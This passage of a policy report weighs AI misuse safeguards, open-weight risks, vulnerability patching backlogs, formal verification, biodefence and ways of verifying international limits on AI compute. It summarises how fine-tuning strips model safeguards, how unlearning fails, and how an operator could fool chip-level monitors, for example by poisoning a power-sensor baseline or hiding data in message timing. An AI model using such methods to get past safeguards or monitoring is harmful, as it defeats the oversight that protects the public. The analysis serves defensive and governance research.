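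Reviewing the remaining flags would take about 1,600 hours. The price is that 595 harmful requests now get through, up from 100.

The second check adds little computing because it runs on only a thousandth of the traffic. Even if it used ten times as much computing power as answering a request, it would add only 1 percent to the total. The first classifier matters more to the total because it must process all the traffic. If it is a fiftieth of the main model's size, it adds very roughly 2 percent. Developers rarely publish the real figures. OpenAI describes the computing power used by one of Astra's monitoring systems as "significant", but that system watches for misbehaviour by the model, not by its users.

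An average false alarm rate also doesn't show how unevenly false alarms may fall on users. Suppose the billion requests come from 5 million people who make 200 each, and all the false alarms fall on the 1 percent who work in biology or security. Those 50,000 people would each get 20 false alarms, or one for every ten requests. They include many of the people who develop vaccines and repair software, so a safeguard can seriously hinder defenders even if it hardly affects the public.

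At launch, a weaker model took over from Fable 5 in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to an Anthropic figure cited in Natural 20's *Mythos 5 just got released*. That figure includes harmful requests, and one session can contain many requests, so it isn't a false alarm rate. In August Anthropic cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 percent, but professional biologists still couldn't use Fable 5 for much of their research.

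### Why a company might loosen its safeguards

Suppose two AI companies have 100 customers each. If only one of them adds a strict filter, four of its customers get annoyed and switch to the rival. The filter also protects any company that uses it from scandals and lawsuits, a benefit worth as much as one customer.

Each company has the equivalent of 101 customers if both keep the filter and 100 if neither does. If only one drops it, that company has 104 and the other has 97. Each company therefore does better by dropping the filter, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both kept it than if neither did.

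Now suppose that a more accurate filter drives away only half a customer on average. If only one company keeps it, that company gets 100.5, which is better than 100, so both keep it without any agreement. Research that reduced the loss from four customers to two would not have changed either company's choice. In a real industry, with many companies that value safeguards differently, each improvement would probably lead a few more to keep them.

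One of Anthropic's biology cases shows this pressure. A platform that resold access to AI models served dozens of life scientists, some of them at military institutions. When Claude refused their requests, the platform sent those requests to a competitor's more permissive model. Claude's safeguards had worked, but the scientists could still get help, and the competitor gained the business.

Some of the largest companies have resisted the pressure to weaken safeguards. By September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all restricted access to the versions of their models with the strongest cyber abilities, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Governments can also counter this pressure, as the export controls on Fable 5 did. Anthropic wants regulation that applies the same rules to every frontier developer, which would remove the advantage of having the weakest safeguards.

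Rushing to launch can even make safeguards stricter for a time. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology requests, including those from legitimate biologists, because refining the classifier first would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

Outsiders can't easily tell a better classifier from a looser one. Anthropic says it checked that the August version still generally catches dangerous biology requests, but its announcement doesn't include a catch rate. Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for flaws, which helps defenders and may also help Anthropic compete.

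### What outside money could add

Companies already pay for most of the work on their own safeguards. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. It also invites outside researchers to report weaknesses. OpenAI uses AI attackers to test its models and has a team that responds around the clock to new weaknesses. A grant to build another classifier for either company would mostly replace money the company would have spent anyway.

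Outside funding is more useful for work that would benefit every developer. One example is an independent test of how often safeguards block legitimate work. Researchers could collect real requests from biologists, doctors and security staff, have experts judge which ones a model should answer, and keep some of the requests secret so that companies can't train on them. If the same team also measured how many harmful requests got through, customers and rivals could see whether a company had improved its safeguards or weakened them. The UK AI Security Institute already does related work, and its *Our Research Agenda* includes building sets of cyber requests that are harmful or harmless on balance, to guide what models refuse.

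A shared system for verifying users could lower the cost of tiered access. A biologist would prove her identity and employer once, instead of separately to each company. Small developers could then offer tiered access without building their own vetting departments. The system would need a quick way to cancel stolen credentials, because a thief could otherwise use them at every participating company.

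Researchers could also look for ways to monitor customers who don't want their conversations stored. For example, a developer might keep only the classifiers' scores for each account and ask for more information if a worrying pattern appeared. Researchers would need to test this against realistic attackers to find out whether it catches enough misuse.

Reducing the compute needed for screening is a less obvious choice for a grant, because large companies already have strong reasons to do this for themselves. OpenAI, for example, uses classifiers that reuse internal signals the main model computes anyway. But a funder could pay for free versions of such tools that smaller developers can use.

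Finally, somebody should repeat the novice trial with current models. The industry's Frontier Model Forum and the philanthropic funder Sentinel Bio helped pay for the first one, so companies may share the cost again. If success were as rare as before, a trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds would need a little over 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A trial that measured how many steps people complete would need fewer participants. A second trial with trained biologists would come closer to the cases that Anthropic found, and the results could show developers which requests they can safely stop blocking.

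## Protecting society once a capability is freely available

Safeguards on hosted models only delay misuse, because open-weight models with the same abilities usually follow within months. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), retraining an open model to remove its safeguards may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, even if the model can withstand thousands of retraining steps.

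Funders can pay for defensive research or for research that makes open models less dangerous. How much funders can achieve before the next open release depends on how quickly defenders work.

### What six months is worth to a defender

Suppose a new hosted model can find flaws in the software that hospitals use, and attackers get an equally good open-weight model six months later. The danger depends on how many of those flaws the hospitals have fixed by then.

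*AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) reports two measurements of patching speed. In one study, organisations took an average of 54.81 days to fix serious flaws in their applications. In another, half of the flaws in third-party components were still open after 358 days.

If a defender has the same chance of fixing each open flaw every day, the share of flaws still open after t days is e^(−t/54.81) for the faster defender and 0.5^(t/358) for the slower one.

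| Time before attackers get the model | Flaws still open, faster defender | Flaws still open, slower defender |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 19% | 84% |
| 6 months | 4% | 70% |
| 12 months | 0.1% | 49% |

If misuse is delayed by one more month after that, the faster defender fixes 42 percent of its remaining flaws, while the slower one fixes only 6 percent. Safeguards that delay misuse are therefore much more valuable if someone also funds faster patching.

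The table is optimistic because it assumes the defender knows about every flaw on the first day. If the faster defender instead finds the flaws at a steady rate over the six months, 29 percent are still open at the end. Early access to the model therefore matters a great deal.

Even a few unpatched flaws can be dangerous. If a hospital starts with 100 serious flaws and each has a 3.5 percent chance of remaining unpatched, the chance that at least one remains is about 97 percent. An attacker would still have to find it and get past the hospital's other protections. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) therefore recommends measures that don't depend on any single patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed logs.

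### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

After a model has learned dangerous material, developers usually make it safe by training it to refuse. Retraining can undo the refusals because the knowledge is still there. "Unlearning" methods try to remove the knowledge, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that they have tended to hide it instead. Researchers have broken leading methods by retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

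In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning about dangerous biology in the first place. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. A simple program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. The strict version of the filter discarded all the flagged documents, about 8 percent of the total. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

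The researchers tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. On the version of the test that is hardest to pass by guessing, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects. The researchers then retrained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models were still substantially resistant to this retraining at the end.

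That attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia chips. At an assumed $4 per chip per hour, it would cost $136, so the cost of computing power wouldn't stop anyone, but a lack of good training material might. The 24,453 documents the team used and the accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

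Filtering fails if the attacker supplies the missing information. When the researchers put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer questions. A second method, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful topics, and this blocked the use of supplied abstracts. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the text. This matters less if the text is easy to find, since the attacker could read it themselves.

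The models were also far smaller than frontier models, handled only text, and answered only multiple-choice questions. A frontier model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it did learn, which this experiment couldn't test.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works best for precise facts that appear in few of the documents. It seems to do little against toxic language. It would probably do little against hacking either, because finding a flaw takes much the same skill as writing good software. Funders should therefore expect more from filtering in biology than in cybersecurity.

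OpenAI has used some of these techniques in its open-weight gpt-oss models. According to Bengio and colleagues, it reported that versions it had retrained for harm did not reach its thresholds for high capability. *Open Technical Problems* identifies no other frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported such a test before release. An independent team could run the same tests on every major open model. The results might come too late to stop a release, but they would show defenders which abilities attackers now have. A failed attack wouldn't prove that a model is safe, because testing every possible attack would take too much computing power.

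A funder could also pay for a well-tested filter that any developer may use for free. Since filtering takes little computing power, a developer would lose little ground in a race by adopting it. But the developer would lose some customers in biology, and one that wants those customers may choose not to use the filter.

### The case for open weights

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open release misses the real weakness, which is that retraining can remove safeguards from almost any model. In one experiment it cites, researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, through OpenAI's own retraining service, using ten examples and less than $0.20. Keeping a model's weights secret is therefore not enough to make it safe. But a company that hosts a model can screen customers' training examples, test the retrained version and shut the service down, and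 nobody can do this for a downloaded copy. The experiment is a good reason to protect retraining services, but it doesn't show that restricting release achieves nothing.

A better argument for open weights is that defenders need models that nobody can take away. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, customers who used it to protect their systems lost it too. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), a paper on who funds evidence about AI-enabled cyberattacks, describes European Commission plans for what to do if a provider restricts or withdraws access. A hospital running an open model on its own computers wouldn't lose access this way. Open weights also keep a few companies from controlling the technology, and they let outsiders study safeguards, which is why O'Brien and colleagues released their own models.

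*Beyond the Binary* (2026) supports open release but recommends that developers invest in safeguards that still work after people modify the model. This approach is sensible for most models. But those safeguards are at an early stage, so they can't yet justify releasing a model that would be catastrophic without them.

As a partial compromise, a developer could give defenders hosted access to a model for six months before publishing the weights. By then, the faster defender in the table would have fixed most of the flaws it found early. Publishing is irreversible, so the delay would also give the developer time to decide against it. The compromise fails if a rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

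### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders this kind of head start. The company let about 50 partners search for flaws in important software using Claude Mythos Preview, a model it hadn't released to the public. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity.

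Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser after testing Claude Mythos, compared with 22 in version 148 after using an earlier Claude model. But only three entries in the security advisory credit Claude, and SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* infers that many of the 271 were probably minor. Mozilla believes an elite human researcher could have found all of them. If so, the gain is in speed and cost, which still matters because few organisations can hire elite researchers.

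Fixing flaws is now much slower than finding them, especially in open-source software, which often depends on volunteer maintainers. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows the status, as of 2 November, of the flaws Anthropic found in open-source software. It excludes flaws that Glasswing partners found in their own products.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
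| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 sent directly by Anthropic | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had thus patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the figures differ because VulnCheck counted entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 includes every fix that maintainers have released, even if they never answered the report.

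Anthropic's figures show faster progress than VulnCheck suggests. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded 421 patches on the same dashboard in early September, so maintainers added 208 patches in about eight weeks. At that rate, clearing the other 4,458 reports would still take more than three years. The true backlog is smaller, because some reports are duplicates or describe harmless bugs.

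Weak reports use up maintainers' time too. Of the findings that both Claude and maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious and maintainers 51.3 percent. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service as not being vulnerabilities. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, and Cornelißen runs his own small scanning project, so neither is disinterested. But the curl figures fit Anthropic's own report that some maintainers have asked it to slow down because they need more time to write patches.

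Paid staff fix flaws in their own code much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security tool, business customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The main shortage in open source therefore seems to be people's time rather than technical knowledge, and a funder can buy that time. Grants could pay maintainers, or pay reviewers to discard bad reports before maintainers see them. Funding another tool that finds flaws would mostly make the queue longer.

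A patch protects only those who install it. Kumari reports that IBM and Red Hat estimated that a flaw in one widely used Java component could be present in about 285,000 applications. Fixing them separately would cost $712.5 million, or $2,500 each. Tools that find affected applications and update them automatically could therefore save far more than a faster patch for the component itself. In a later update on Glasswing, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed.

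For now, defenders can sensibly start by fixing the software flaws that attackers are known to have used. Roughly 95,000 flaws had been catalogued in 2026 by mid-November, but only about 200 were on the US government's list of those known to have been used in attacks, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Leaving the rest until later will become less safe as AI makes it easier to turn them into working attacks.

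### Proving that software is safe

Formal verification can rule out a whole class of flaws. An expert writes a specification, which is an exact statement of what a program must or must not do. A person or an AI then looks for a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification, and a small, separate program checks every step of the proof. The AI doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the checker rejects faulty proofs.

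Formal verification used to be too slow for most software. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from a British government research funder, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year.

AI has made software verification much faster. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report from РБК-Украина, explains that Claude turned existing tests into specifications and proved that the compiled machine code met them, and a separate tool, Rocq, checked the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the new version. One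 bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so ordinary testing had missed it.

The guarantees are narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 entry points into the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, and show that a program exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They apply only to programs that do one thing at a time, are compiled for RISC-V processors and run in a simplified model of Linux. Most servers use other processors, so the proofs don't directly cover the versions most people run.

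A program can also be dangerous without crashing. In autumn 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in some installations of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Those installations accepted any password that was long enough for accounts that shouldn't have allowed passwords. Proving that OpenSSH never crashes wouldn't have revealed the flaw, which was in the program's logic.

Such logic bugs are easier to find when the reviewer knows which rule the program should follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test with 21 known bugs. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of them from the source code alone, and 20 when the researchers also gave it the rule that each bug broke. Newer models remembered many of the older bugs from training, but memory is unlikely to explain this difference, since the bugs were the same both times.

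A funder could pay experts to write and publish specifications for widely used software. That would help both people who prove programs correct and people who review them. The specifications would be hard to finish, though, because, as Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*, designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application. Publishing them would also help attackers look for places where the software violates them.

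ARIA's May 2026 call offers £20 million to find out what AI-assisted proofs can achieve. Three to six teams will get about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build important security software and prove key properties of it. A separate team, with £2 million to £3 million, will attack what they build. Work runs in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building, one for the attack and one for choosing the next target. The schedule allows eight cycles from September 2026 to November 2027. ARIA expects each building team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, which over eight cycles could take up about half of the team's budget.

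The attacking team is the best feature of the design. A proof is only as good as its specification and assumptions, and the attackers will show a team within weeks if it has proved the wrong thing.

ARIA believes that proofs could eventually give defenders the advantage in "pure cyber", its term for attacks that work only by sending data to a computer. If a program is proven to stay within its permitted behaviour, no input can make it misbehave. But pure cyber excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit wrongly configured systems or tamper with suppliers. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would leave most of today's losses, and attackers would probably move to the remaining methods.

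### Defences against biological attacks

Biological defences have to make an attack harder to prepare, detect an outbreak early, or prevent infection, because there is no equivalent of a software patch to protect people against a new virus.

Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders. Software compares each ordered sequence with those of known dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If it finds a match, staff check who the customer is and why they want the DNA.

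Many large suppliers already screen voluntarily through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members hold, by its own estimate, about 80 percent of world capacity. But attackers can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so raising coverage from 80 to 90 percent may achieve little if the remaining suppliers are easy to find. Legally requiring all suppliers to screen would do more, and the requirement should also cover the desktop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA. Free screening software would help small suppliers comply. Screening also needs regular testing, since AI tools may help people design dangerous sequences that don't resemble known ones.

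Early detection relies on reading the genetic material in wastewater or in samples from travellers. Analysts look for a known threat, or for an unfamiliar sequence that becomes more common from week to week. Suppose infections double every four days in a city of 5 million. A system that can detect an outbreak once one person in 1,000 is infected will do so at 5,000 infections. A system that can detect it only once one person in 100 is infected will do so at 50,000, about 13 days later.

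A virus that is ten times rarer takes roughly ten times as much sequencing to find. Each doubling of the sequencing budget therefore allows detection about one doubling time earlier, or four days in this example. The extra time is useful only if officials have decided beforehand how to use it.

Protective equipment works against airborne diseases that nobody has identified yet. Reusable respirators have a flexible facepiece and replaceable filters, and can last for years. At an assumed price of $30, equipping 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, or $150 million a year if the respirators last ten years. Giving each worker a disposable mask at $1 a day would cost $5 billion for a single 100-day emergency. Reusable respirators look like much better value, provided workers get them before an outbreak and know how to wear them. A philanthropic funder could pay for comfort trials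 or a pilot in one hospital system, though it can't buy a national stockpile.

### Getting evidence before it goes out of date

Defenders also need to know which attacks AI has made possible. The Paris Peace Forum and the French research centre CeSIA asked researchers and funders in ten countries who pays for research on this. They found that work combining AI security with ordinary cybersecurity often has no natural funder, because each field judges proposals by its own standards.

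Researchers described five obstacles:

- The two fields have no shared way of describing threats.
- Teams can't reproduce each other's tests.
- Developers decide who gets access to the best models and can withdraw it.
- Independent teams have too little computing power, so they may underestimate what a model can do.
- Few careers reward people for learning both fields.

Open weights remove the third obstacle for the models they cover, which is another argument in their favour.

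Slow funding makes all this worse. A representative of one American philanthropy said that five months from the call for proposals to payment was likely the best case. In early 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months. By the time a researcher receives a grant, the models may be able to complete tasks twice as long as they could when the call went out.

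The paper also reports that for every $400 that goes into advancing AI, about $1 of philanthropic money goes into AI safety and security. This ratio is a poor guide to the funding shortfall because it leaves out what governments and companies spend on safety. It is also inconsistent with the paper's own figures: hundreds of billions of dollars for advancing AI and about $200 million for safety and security would give a ratio of at least 1,000 to 1.

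Philanthropy has begun to fill the funding gap. In July 2026, the Hewlett Foundation pledged $100 million over five years to a programme that includes protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled threats. The Forum wants funders and researchers to agree on a list of priorities and planned to present the first results in November. It also describes methods that funders in other fields have tried, such as reserving money for risky proposals or drawing lots among proposals that reviewers can't rank. A simpler step would be to approve a pool of money in advance, so that staff can pay for an urgent test within weeks.

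### Whether defence eases the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team model, better defences would work like lower enmity. If the leading team had a lead of 0.3, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.75 would raise its chosen safety level from 0.3 to 0.4 and reduce the risk of disaster from 70 to 60 percent. But this assumes that fear of attack drives the race, and no government is known to have slowed its AI programme because its hospitals had better cybersecurity.

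Vulnerability research can increase fear instead, because a newly found flaw is useful to attackers until people install the fix. An Anthropic researcher reported a flaw in Linux that could let an outsider take over a server without logging in, and Claude wrote a working attack to demonstrate it. Linux developers released a fix in mid-October 2026, but two major distributors, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their systems as vulnerable on 31 October. An earlier edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that by then about 2.1 million servers were potentially exposed and someone was already scanning the internet, apparently for them, but that no mass attack had been seen.

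Keeping a flaw secret until a patch is ready may help less than it used to. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues, in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), that AI agents can turn small public clues into working attacks. A published patch is one such clue because it shows which lines were wrong.

The cost of attacking is also falling. In October, OpenAI used an unreleased model to produce 948 working attacks on Linux for about $1.2 million. Each would let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it. OpenAI is reporting the flaws so that developers can fix them, but an intelligence service could pay for the same search and keep the results secret. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier disputes that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. If he is right, restricting Mythos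 gave defenders less of a head start than Anthropic hoped.

A rival government may also see a defensive programme as a threat. Anthropic planned to extend Glasswing together with the United States and allied governments, and a model that finds flaws in American software will find them in Chinese software too. Beijing might reasonably respond by rushing to build its own model. Fixes to open-source software are more reassuring, because China also runs Linux and gets the same patches.

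Respirators and wastewater monitoring are the safest defensive investments for a funder worried about an arms race, since they give an attacker almost nothing. Proofs that software is correct are almost as safe, although a failed attempt can reveal a bug. Large-scale searches for flaws are the riskiest, but a funder can reduce the risk by paying people to fix flaws before paying anyone to find more.

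## Verifying limits on AI development

Two states that would both prefer a joint slowdown may still race if neither can check whether the other has slowed down. Suppose each state gets a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 4, so each does better by racing, whatever the other does.

Inspections can make cheating less attractive. Suppose inspectors catch a cheating state with probability p, and its rival then starts racing again. Cheating is worth 4 × (1 − p) + 1 × p, or 4 − 3p, so keeping the agreement is better if p is above one-third. If a secret lead were worth 10 instead of 4, p would have to be above about 78 percent. States that expect advanced AI to bring decisive power will therefore want much more reliable inspections than states that expect modest gains.

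In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin School, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out that new ways to verify missiles late in the Cold War helped lead to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The report rates limits on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. This estimate assumes that developers can spread training across many small sites and that militaries use AI in secret. But it is a judgement and depends on governments wanting the checks.

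### What inspectors would have to check

Some limits on AI development are harder to verify than others. Gan lists what a regulator would have to observe under several rules. Under a complete pause, inspectors need to confirm only that no computer is training or improving a model. If developers may use only older models for AI research, inspectors have to know which model the developers are using.

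Most proposals limit computing power because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats a limit on training computation as a stand-in for safety because researchers can't yet define a safe model precisely enough for a treaty.

The computation used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their maximum speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the running time. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. To enforce a limit, inspectors therefore need to know where the chips are, how much computation they did, and how much of it was for training.

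A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of spotting false records but only a 20 percent chance of finding a secret data centre, the state will build a secret data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), therefore recommends several independent methods for each check.

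### Where the chips are

Timing a chip's reply to a signal can prove roughly where the chip is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a trusted server at a known location contacts the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip from a server in Kuala Lumpur means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China.

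Slowing the reply only makes the chip look further away. To make it look closer, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a device near the server. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, but the lack of replies would give inspectors a reason to visit.

The technique has worked on Nvidia's H100 chips, but it doesn't show who is using them. Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries' data centres, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes.

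#### From a think tank to Nvidia

IAPS is the think tank that promoted location checks before Nvidia adopted them. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, it argues that a check can be worthwhile even if smugglers can evade it, as long as evading it makes smuggling more expensive.

In May 2025, members of both US parties introduced the Chip Security Act. It would have required location checks on exported advanced chips within 180 days of becoming law, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. In July, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also allowed on-site audits or certificates from American companies that control the chips.

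That December, Nvidia presented optional software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays, according to *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*. But in March 2026 the semiconductor industry's association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

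Support for the bill grew in November, when Nvidia came under scrutiny over Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under US investigation for allegedly smuggling chips to China. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its tool, now called Fleet Intelligence. The announcement came a day before Nvidia's chief executive was due to face Congress, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

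The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. It wasn't yet law as of 4 December 2026, but Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

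The think tank's work probably helped by making a practical method available when politicians wanted one. But Nvidia made its tool compulsory only under pressure from Congress, so a funder shouldn't expect a good report alone to have this effect.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips so far, a small share of Nvidia's total. Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone, according to one estimate cited by Baker and colleagues. The tool can cryptographically confirm the identity of chips from Nvidia's two newest generations but not of the older Hopper chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia also hasn't said when the requirement takes effect or exactly how audits will confirm locations.

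### Signed records from the chip

A chip's security features could produce a signed record of its work, showing which program it ran, on what data, and which model resulted. Instead of the data, the record would contain hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Any change to a file changes its hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. An operator can therefore commit to a set of records now and reveal the contents later, if at all.

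The operator could cheat by breaking the chip's protections, deleting records, or disguising a forbidden program as a permitted one. Current protections, which also guard model weights against theft, probably wouldn't stop a state. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 flaws discovered in 2024 in security technologies of this kind made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Engineers often can't fix hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

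Simple versions already exist. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that signs records of training, but only for small models that work on images or tables. The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic to run safety tests without exposing either side's secrets. A more ambitious proposal would require several parties to sign their approval before a large training run could start. No prototype of this exists, and designers would have to decide what happens when one party doesn't answer, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

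### Devices outside the chip

Engineers can design a separate monitoring device for security alone, without slowing the AI chip or waiting for the next generation of chips. James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple develop this idea in *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees for AI compute* (2025), a report that ARIA commissioned. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. In a stricter version, the chips and the device share a tamper-proof enclosure, and the device stops the chips from doing forbidden work.

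An operator could try to open the enclosure without leaving a trace, and a manufacturer could hide a spying function in the device. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple, published designs and having both sides take apart a random sample of finished devices. The strongest versions would also need redesigned hardware around the chips, so they are further from being ready.

A less ambitious design watches only the connections between a data centre and the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that works as follows:

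1. The gateway intercepts every message entering or leaving and calculates its hash.
2. It sends the hashes to the inspectors through an optical splitter, which lets the operator see exactly what they receive.
3. The operator stores the original messages.
4. Inspectors later pick some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching messages to a secure facility.
5. Computers there repeat the declared work and report whether it matches, without showing the messages to the inspectors.

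The operator might hide information in the timing of messages or in their technical labels, so the gateway changes the timing and replaces some labels with random numbers that both sides help to generate. The gateway can't detect a hidden cable or an employee carrying out a drive, so the building needs physical monitoring too. It makes the results of secret training hard to get out of the building but doesn't prevent the training itself, so it is little use against an operator that plans to use its secret model inside. Cankaya and colleagues have designed the gateway but not built it.

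#### Detecting training from electric current

A chip's electricity use changes with the work it does, and a sensor can measure this without access to the operator's data. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Software was trained only on the declared work, which was answering requests and sitting idle, and then flagged anything different.

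The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, usually within about three seconds. In 8.8 hours of work without forbidden training, it raised one false alarm.

An operator can defeat the system by corrupting the recordings used to set it up. When Kimpson added 18 periods (90 seconds) of training to the 340 periods used to set the alarm's threshold, the system no longer detected one form of hidden training at all. It still caught undisguised training and raised no extra alarms on honest work, so a simple test wouldn't have revealed the problem. Inspectors would need full control of the chip while making these recordings.

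Kimpson's experiment used one chip and a small model, and the operator didn't adapt its disguises to the detector. At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could instead look for the same pattern on thousands of chips at once, since a large training run needs that many, but the experiment couldn't test this.

### Re-running samples

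Inspectors can check a declared computation by repeating small parts of it. During training, the operator regularly saves the state of the model and gives the inspectors a hash of each saved state. The inspectors then choose at random a stretch of training between two consecutive saved states. Trusted computers start from the first state, repeat the stretch with the declared program and data, and compare the result with the second. The operator has to hand over the hashes before it learns which stretches the inspectors will choose. Otherwise, it could prepare honest records for only those stretches.

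If a share p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For a 95 percent chance, k must be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 ÷ p.

| Share of records that are false | Random checks for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

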